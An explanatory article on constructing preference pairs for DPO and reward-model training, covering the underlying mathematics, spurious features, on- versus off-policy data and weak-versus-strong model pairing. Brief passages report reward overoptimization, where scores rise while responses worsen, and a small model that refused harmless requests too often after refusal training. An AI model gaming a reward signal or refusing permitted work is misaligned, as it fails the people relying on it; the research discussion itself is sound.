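# How to build preference pairs for training language models: selecting, truncating and editing responses

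## What a preference pair is and what training takes from it

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing writing and then, usually, to imitate example answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Neither stage gives the model much information about which of two plausible answers is better. Preference training supplies that information through preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as better. The response marked better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

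Developers collect comparisons because comparing two responses is easier than grading one. An open-ended request rarely has one right answer for a model to copy, and a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 (an example from Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*) can often still pick the more accurate of two. But the label is purely relative, so it is the same whether both responses are poor or both are excellent.

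The labels come from people, from other models, or from a mixture. One dataset in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) contains 170,000 dialogues collected by the AI developer Anthropic, each ending in two model-written responses and a human choice between them. Recent open models rely heavily on machine labels. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a large Qwen3 model scored responses against written rubrics, and 245,898 pairs remained after filtering. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using a frontier model to judge over 200,000 pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture, in which the developers' own reward model scored samples for writing prompts, while people built and labelled the pairs about following instructions.

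### From a label to a reward

Pairs have two main uses, and both rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on how far apart the rewards are:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

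Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for winner), $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, it is about 0.73, and if higher by 3, about 0.95. Human judgement is surely more complicated than this, but the formula can be computed during training.

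The older use of pairs is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. The developers then have the language model generate new responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in its training pairs.

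Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to skip the separate reward model. Call the language model in training the policy, $\pi_\theta$, meaning a probability distribution over responses with adjustable weights $\theta$, and call the frozen copy the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any given reward, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

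$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability this policy gives a response $y$ divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

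$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

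The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\rho_\theta$ is the same ratio for the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its logarithm is the log-ratio. Each $\beta\log\rho_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a response: positive if the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write it, negative if less. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin. (A separate reward model has a margin too, the difference between its two scores.)

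The *Index SLM Technical Report* uses $\beta=0.1$. If, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted preference is $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were zero, the predicted preference was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

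With a small $\beta$, the policy's probabilities must change a lot before it predicts a label confidently. To predict this label with 90% confidence, the two log-ratios would have to be about 22 apart, compared with 5 now. A pair also has less influence on the weights as the policy gets it right, because its gradient is scaled by one minus the predicted preference. This factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38 here, and would be above 0.5 if the policy ranked the two responses the wrong way round.

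### Only the difference counts

If the log-ratios are instead −1 and −6, the implicit rewards become −0.1 and −0.6. The margin is still 0.5 and the loss is unchanged, even though the policy is now less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response. This happens in practice and is called likelihood displacement. A reward model's predicted preferences also depend only on the differences between rewards. Zhao shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these preferences unchanged. A raw reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

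What holds for scores also holds for the properties of the text. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work with a simplified policy in which a response is a list of measurable features, such as whether the answer is right or how many bullet points it has, and the log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a normalizing term. The normalizing term cancels within a pair, just as $Z(x)$ did, and the margin becomes

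$$\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^{\top}\big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is how far training has moved their weights. If both responses are equally polite, the entry for politeness in the difference is zero. No change in the weight on politeness can alter the margin, so the pair gives training no reason to make one. If the chosen response is right and also has four more bullet points, both entries are nonzero, and nothing in the loss says which of them earned the label.

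One such pair does little harm, because in the next pair the wrong answer may have the bullet points. The harm comes when the difference consistently favors one side. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO on this simplified policy is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The first training step moves each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses across the dataset. Any feature that is more common on the chosen side therefore gains weight in that step, even if the maker of the pairs disliked it or never noticed it. Length is the best-known example. Collecting more pairs the same way does not help, because the average converges to the same nonzero value.

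A pair has an intended feature, which is the quality its maker wants to teach. It usually also has spurious features, which correlate with the label but should not decide it. The mathematics is exact only for the simplified policy. A real network has no fixed list of features, and making one response more likely and another less likely can also change the probability of wording they share. A shared property therefore teaches nothing directly, but training can still affect it indirectly.

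### Selecting, truncating and editing

A dataset maker who wants to control the difference can do three things to the responses.

Selecting means generating several responses and deciding which two to pair. For example, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled five reports per prompt, scored them, and paired the highest with the lowest only if the highest score was at least 4 and the lowest at most 3. Prompts whose samples were all similar produced no pair.

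Truncating means cutting responses short before training. If two 900-token answers are cut to their first 300 tokens, any later differences between them are lost, and the label that someone gave to the full answers now applies only to their openings. One practical reason to limit length is memory, because each training example contains two responses. For this reason, *EngGPT2* (2026) allowed sequences of 32,000 tokens in supervised fine-tuning but only 16,000 in the preference stage. A length filter, such as the 3,600-token one in *Apertus 1.5*, removes long examples entirely, so it is a form of selecting rather than truncating.

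Editing means making one response out of the other. For example, someone changes one number in a correct answer to make it wrong, then marks the original as chosen. Nearly all the other text is identical in both responses, so its effect on training cancels. An edit can also change the surface of a response while keeping its substance. Moya and colleagues edit preferred responses this way and label the new pairs at random, so that the surface difference doesn't predict which response is chosen. They call such a pair a tie.

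### How results are measured

The most direct test of a trained reward is its accuracy on pairs held out from training, meaning how often the chosen response gets the higher reward. Random guessing scores 50%. The test works for both a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward. *RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark of prompts with chosen and rejected responses, ranked the two kinds together.

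High accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence if those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a companion post to the spurious-correlation paper, gives an example. The researchers used DPO to train a small Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities decided which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with the right answer in the training data. The model scored 92% on new pairs with the same correlation and 64% on pairs with the correlation reversed.

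Independent benchmarks partly help with this. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts and, in most categories, sets one chosen response against three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The best reward model in the comparison scored 84.1%. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, however, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and a high-scoring reward model often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

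Benchmarks also contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches labelled text for shortcuts, found that length and formatting help separate chosen from rejected responses in parts of RewardBench 2. It found no such cue in the category for precise instructions. Because the search covered only the data, it shows that a reward model could benefit from these cues, but not whether any does.

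Accuracy evaluates the reward, so evaluators judge the policy itself by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output is preferred to a baseline's. The judge is usually a strong language model. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 compared model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against human raters, who preferred DPO's summaries to those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's only 47% of the time when asked simply which summary was better, because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the question also mentioned conciseness, the figure rose to 54%, which made DPO the winner.

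The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this bias statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built it for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with a GPT-4 model as judge. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much longer the response is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its responses had been as long as the baseline's.

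Their most telling check compared the baseline model with itself, which should give a win rate of 50%. Asking the model to be concise lowered the ordinary win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. Length control narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction is only partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length requested, so even an adjusted win rate is hard to interpret without the average response length.

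## Taking responses from the model being trained or from other models

Selecting, truncating and editing all start from existing responses, so a dataset maker first has to decide where to get them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy pairs as pairs generated with the model being trained (the policy) or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy responses come from people, other models or a much older version of the policy. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, is off-policy for almost everyone who trains on it. For each of about 64,000 prompts, its makers collected four responses from various language models and had GPT-4 score them. The usual paired version takes the best-scoring response as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

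Developers can reuse one off-policy dataset for many models, and some skip the judge by labelling a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker one's. On-policy pairs require sampling new responses for every new model and a judge to compare them. The distinction is a matter of degree, because a dataset sampled from the starting model is on-policy at the first training step and slightly less so after every update. Developers can also mix the two sources. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) describes drawing from the fine-tuned model and from an off-policy dataset with equal probability.

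### How distribution shift does its damage

Distribution shift is a difference between the responses in a model's training data and those it later produces or has to score. Suppose a model invents a citation in three out of ten answers about history, and its developers train it with DPO on responses from other models that never do this. No pair contains an invented citation, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to stop inventing them.

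The loss falls because the policy changes the probability of text it would hardly ever write. If it cuts the probability of a rejected response from one in $10^{60}$ to one in $10^{63}$, the margin grows by about 0.69 at $\beta=0.1$, but no user will notice. Any benefit has to come indirectly, through changes to the policy's ordinary answers, which depend on the same weights. This benefit can be large, but the maker of the pairs doesn't control it.

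*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives how many preference pairs are needed to train a simplified policy built on a weighted sum of features. The constant $C$ measures how poorly the sampled responses cover the variation that matters under the ideal policy. Training only on pairs from the starting policy takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, while DPO with fresh samples in every round takes about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Reaching an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 therefore takes 100 times as many pairs with the first method but only twice as many with the second, because each round of fresh sampling brings the policy closer to the ideal and makes its next samples more informative.

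The result assumes large enough batches and a labeller whose preferences follow the true reward. Kim, Yun and colleagues also construct a sampling scheme, computed before training, that converges in two rounds. So carefully designed off-policy data can work well.

Distribution shift also affects a separate reward model. It is trained on responses from the starting model, but during reinforcement learning it scores responses from a policy that has changed. A cue that matched the labels on the old responses may not track preferences on the new ones. The reward model's scores keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more pairs from the old source may not fix this. A reward model can't represent human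 preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data, and the best approximation would be different for a different set of responses.

Their remedy reuses the old pairs with new weights. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, each pair's loss counts in proportion to

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

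so pairs that the current policy would be likelier to write count for more, and nobody has to label anything new. On a summarization task, a one-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6%, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges.

The reweighting may not have achieved much of this. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty so that it kept the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with a single random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep training stable, they also had to flatten the weights heavily by raising the ratios to the power 0.001, which turns even a million into about 1.01.

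### The case for on-policy sampling in 2024

By 2024, many developers were training with DPO on fixed datasets, and it was unclear what they gave up by not sampling during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on four public datasets, using IPO, a relative of DPO. Both versions started from the same labelled pairs. The offline version trained the policy on them directly, while the online version first trained a preference model on them and then used it to label fresh samples from the current policy.

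When both versions were the same distance from the starting model, the online version generally had a higher win rate against a fixed baseline, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The online version used no extra human labels, so its advantage came from applying the same information to the policy's own text.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset convincingly explained it, and larger policies didn't close it. The offline policies were better at telling chosen from rejected responses, but worse at writing. Generating the fixed pairs with a model close to the starting policy did help offline training.

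*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also found that on-policy sampling usually helps. In their experiments, it mattered most when the starting model rarely produced high-reward responses, and offline training could be enough when the model was already likely to produce them.

### When other models' responses work better

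Later work found that the usual advice fails for some models. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (ICLR 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues kept the prompts and the labeller the same and varied only where the responses came from. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy answered each UltraFeedback prompt twice. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds.

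The main experiment used three models. Meta had already done preference training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. Each model went through two rounds of DPO with every combination of sources. The table gives the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points. Its second column is the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the model's own responses to UltraFeedback's before the round began.

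| Model before the round | Own responses preferred | Gain from off-policy pairs | Gain from on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, start | 0.62 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Llama-3, after an off-policy round | 0.66 | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Llama-3, after an on-policy round | 0.69 | +2.32 | +10.48 |
| Zephyr, start | 0.40 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr, after an off-policy round | 0.66 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Zephyr, after an on-policy round | 0.58 | +8.52 | +5.46 |
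| Phi-2, start | 0.23 | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Phi-2, after an off-policy round | 0.25 | +0.47 | −1.05 |
| Phi-2, after an on-policy round | 0.23 | +1.52 | +1.34 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs were about three times as effective as off-policy pairs for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. After one round of training on off-policy pairs, on-policy pairs became more effective than off-policy pairs for Zephyr too.

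Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about what the judge rewards and seldom produces a good response, so comparing two of its own samples improves it little and it needs diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already produces good responses and gains more from high-quality pairs.

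To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on samples from Llama-3. These were off-policy for Zephyr and better than UltraFeedback's responses. A GPT-4 judge preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses about 59% of the time after adjusting for length. But they were less diverse, meaning that the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair stayed closer together. When training started with the Llama-3 pairs, Zephyr gained only 5.4 points, about as much as from its own samples. After an off-policy round, it gained 8.6 points from the Llama-3 pairs, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback pairs.

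That fits the two stages, but Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own samples at the same stage. It was still slightly behind the original Llama-3 on AlpacaEval at that point, so response quality is unlikely to explain the extra four points. How close the responses are to the policy's own probably matters too.

The first-stage result seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy sampling most useful when good responses were unlikely, but the set-ups differ. Reinforcement learning samples continually, so a policy can approach good responses in many small steps. Sun and colleagues took one batch per round from a model that might not yet have been able to generate good responses, and compared it with a dataset whose answers PairRM usually ranked higher.

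### Testing which stage a model is in

Their test for the boundary is the second column of the table. For each of $N$ prompts, it takes two responses from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset, and the judge makes all four comparisons across the two sources:

$$s=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{1}\big[\,y^{\text{on}}_i \succ y^{\text{off}}_j\,\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the judge prefers the on-policy response and 0 otherwise. A score below 0.5 puts the model in the first stage, and a higher score puts it in the second. The formula in the paper has the two sources swapped, but the paper's thresholds and results only make sense in the form given here. Sun and colleagues estimate that computing the score with 2,000 prompts takes about 3.2% of the resources needed for one training epoch.

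The test is based on a hypothetical text distribution whose log-probability differences exactly match the judge's preferences. The better source of pairs is the one closer to this distribution. Nobody can compute it, so Sun and colleagues instead compare how often each source ranks responses in the same order as the judge. They assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, so they only need to count how often the judge prefers each source's responses.

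They repeated the DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Both scored below 0.5 throughout and did better with off-policy pairs, although Pythia got worse in the first round with either source. Across the five models, the test correctly predicts the better source in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because only Zephyr crosses the boundary; Llama-3 is always above it and the other three models are always below it. The one wrong prediction was for Zephyr. After an on-policy round, its PairRM score was 0.58, but off-policy pairs helped it more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's samples, which a GPT-4 judge, unlike PairRM, preferred less than half the time (46% after adjusting for length).

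A second training method, SLiC-HF, gave broadly similar results on the three main models, except in one case with Llama-3. After an off-policy round, the model scored 0.66 on the test, which meant it should use on-policy pairs next. When it did, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, a drop that did not occur with DPO.

### Repeating the cycle

Developers who choose on-policy data often collect it in rounds. They sample responses from the current policy, score them, train on the resulting pairs and sample again from the new policy. This keeps the pairs close to what the policy writes, but any error in the scorer pushes the policy in the same direction every round. If the scorer slightly favors confident wording, the policy writes more confidently after one round, and in the next round the scorer picks the more confident of two already confident answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations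 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that such errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. This is because no pair then contains a more cautious answer that anyone could mark as better.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, measured this drift in a 7-billion-parameter model. After initial DPO training on 10,000 pairs, the model went through four more rounds with 5,000 new prompts each. PairRM scored the samples in one version, and the policy's own implicit reward scored them in another. The mix of qualities that GPT-4o found in the responses, such as clarity or a particular tone, moved further and further from the initial model's. The average response grew from 1,409 characters after the initial training to 1,709 with PairRM and 2,412 with the policy's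 own reward.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 9.9% to 13.1% and 14.2%, but over the same rounds both versions became worse at matching human judgments of honesty and harmlessness. Kim, Yoon and colleagues reduced the drift by assigning qualities to the prompts in the same proportions as in the original human data and asking for those qualities in the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's message. Responses then averaged 1,187 characters and the win rate reached 15.2%.

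Repeated collection can also reduce errors, depending on who labels the new samples. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated human labellers with a large reward model, whose labels they treated as correct. In each of four rounds, they used it to label new responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and used the small model to train the policy. The small model's scores moved closer to the large model's each round, with diminishing gains after the third. The best results came from training the small model on the pairs from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each time. Policies that started from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover.

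New rounds can therefore fix a reward model that scores unfamiliar text wrongly, because they supply correct labels for that text, but they can't fix the labeller's own errors. In the experiment by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, the labels came either from PairRM, which never changed, or from the policy's own reward, which changed each round only by training on its own earlier labels. Neither version included anything that could reveal the scorer's mistakes.

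### Refusals in the Index model

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a case where the source of the responses mattered for teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests. The developers, at the Chinese video company Bilibili, were training a 1.9-billion-parameter model. In their first scheme, the chosen response was a human-written refusal and the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's own answer. In the second, they told the model in the system prompt to refuse and used its own refusal as the chosen response.

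The developers trained the model towards its own refusals instead of human-written ones. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. The developers reported that training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, and that using the model's own refusals avoided both problems.

This makes sense because in the first scheme every chosen response comes from people and every rejected one from the model, so any habits of wording that distinguish people from the model also distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. When the model writes both responses, more of the difference between them is whether the model refuses.

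But the report gives no refusal rates, perplexities or forgetting scores for the two schemes, and its evaluation of the chat model covers five categories unrelated to safety. The one example pair also suggests another explanation. The prompt asks how to make a computer virus. The human-written refusal is a general apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal names the request. A model that learns to favor an all-purpose apology may well start refusing harmless questions, whoever wrote the apology. The report doesn't describe a test with human-written refusals that name the request, which would have separated the two explanations.

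### Choosing by the state of the starting model

A reasonable rule is to compare the starting model's own responses with those in the off-policy dataset, on a couple of thousand prompts and preferably with more than one judge. If the model's responses usually lose, developers should first train it on diverse pairs from other models, then repeat the comparison after a round of training. If its responses usually win, they should sample from the model itself and draw new samples as it changes.

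The evidence for on-policy sampling with a capable starting model is fairly good, since it comes from several groups using different datasets and methods. The evidence for starting a weak model on other models' responses is thinner, since it comes from four models of at most 7 billion parameters, one small labeller and one benchmark. Only Zephyr shows the switch from one source to the other, and it also shows that a score of 0.58 is too close to the boundary to decide between them.

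## Pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's

Developers can build preference pairs without a judge by having two models of clearly different ability answer every prompt. They always mark the stronger model's response as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected.

Always preferring the stronger model's answer produces some wrong labels, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. It preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked such labels against known answers for seven pairs of models. Only about a fifth of the preference pairs had one right and one wrong answer. In those pairs, the right answer was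 labeled as preferred 84–89% of the time on search tasks, but 66–67% of the time on grade-school mathematics.

### Weak authors and a stronger student

According to the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, neither of the models that write the two responses has to be better than the model in training (the student). The difference in quality between the responses, the delta, can improve the student even when the chosen response is no better than what the student already writes, so that imitating it would be useless or harmful.

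They first tested this with an easily counted stand-in for quality, the number of bold section headings. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it on responses with exactly two or three.

| Training | Bold sections written afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Supervised, on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
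| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised training moved the model towards the number in the examples. DPO trained it to favour higher numbers, and the pairs set no upper limit. In one sample response, the trained model put almost every word in bold.

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Its developers had built their preference data by sampling responses from strong models and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Generating these responses took about 6% of the original computation.

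The student averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks before preference training, and the Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 57.5. DPO on pairs containing that model's responses raised the student's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original data. Geng and colleagues, like the Tülu developers, reported the best of five random seeds, so the two datasets are best regarded as equally good. Even pairs from Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised the student's average to 59.3, although the stronger of the two scored only 45.8.

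Supervised training on weak responses did much worse than DPO. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen responses in the remaining pairs lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes the same limit with a strong model's responses. It found that more supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but pairing the same texts with much weaker responses made them useful again.

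### Why two weak models can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector that sorts inputs into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to an ideal vector $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles for the stronger and weaker authors, whose unit vectors are $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. Training the student to prefer the stronger author's labels moves it, on average, in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$. The part of this movement that points towards the ideal is

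$$(\theta_c-\theta_r)^{\top}\theta^*=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

which is positive whenever the chosen author is more accurate, however poor both are. Errors that the two authors share cancel, just as shared features cancel in a pair. The other errors still move the student, but in a space with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. For a student that is 80% accurate and authors that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible pairs of authors improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

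The 90% figure depends on the two models' errors being drawn at random. Real models may differ systematically in ways unrelated to quality, and training then pushes the student toward the stronger model's traits in those respects too.

### Which gaps help

A wider gap in ability between the two models helps up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average score gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. The 72-billion-parameter model had written the chosen responses in these datasets, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters had written the rejected ones. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behavior, since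 even the rejected responses were much better than its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* emphasizes the quality of the chosen response more than the gap between the two responses.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before answering. They took every rejected response from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the chosen responses from increasingly capable models with up to 49 billion parameters. They then trained Nemotron-8B on these pairs, using mathematics problems as prompts. Taking the chosen responses from a stronger model made little difference to Nemotron-8B's results in mathematics but steadily improved its results in science and coding. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much more.

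A judge also scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened on all five as stronger models wrote the chosen responses. The gap in the coherence of the steps grew from 0.96 to 2.08. But it had already reached 2.01 when Nemotron-8B wrote the chosen responses, so the judge's scores can explain little of any further gain from using the largest model.

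To test whether the student simply learns to prefer right answers, Lee and colleagues sampled all the responses from one model, Nemotron-4B, so that the source of a response no longer predicted whether it was chosen or rejected. They trained the student on four kinds of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. Right over wrong worked best, but all four kinds, even wrong over right, raised the student's accuracy in mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%.

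Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Their experiment shows that correctness explains little of the gain, but it doesn't establish that the chosen responses in the wrong-over-right pairs were better reasoned. Some of the gain may come from running DPO on this kind of text, regardless of which response is labeled as better. Training on the same pairs with random labels would help separate these explanations. Reversing the labels did hurt in one experiment by Geng and colleagues. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the opposite preference lowered the score to 63.2.

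The model that writes the rejected responses can be much weaker than the student. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained students with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. Every chosen program came from GPT-4o and passed its tests, and every rejected program failed at least one, so only the model that wrote the failed program varied. Failures from smaller models worked better in all 18 combinations on the main coding test, even though the case for on-policy data would favor using the student's own failures. For a 14-billion-parameter student, replacing failures from a model of its own size with failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.3%.

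Cai and colleagues then attached the small models' failed programs to the wrong prompts, and in a further test also shuffled the tokens. Both versions still worked better than gibberish of the same length. The student therefore learned partly from general properties of the small models' code, not only from specific mistakes.

A difference in size between the two models does not guarantee that their pairs will help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by running searches, using pairs from several model families. Pairs from the ZeroSearch models with 7 and 3 billion parameters, which are trained with another language model that imitates a search engine, lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score on the MuSiQue benchmark by 1.3 points. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the imitation differed between the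 two sizes, so the models came to differ in more than skill.

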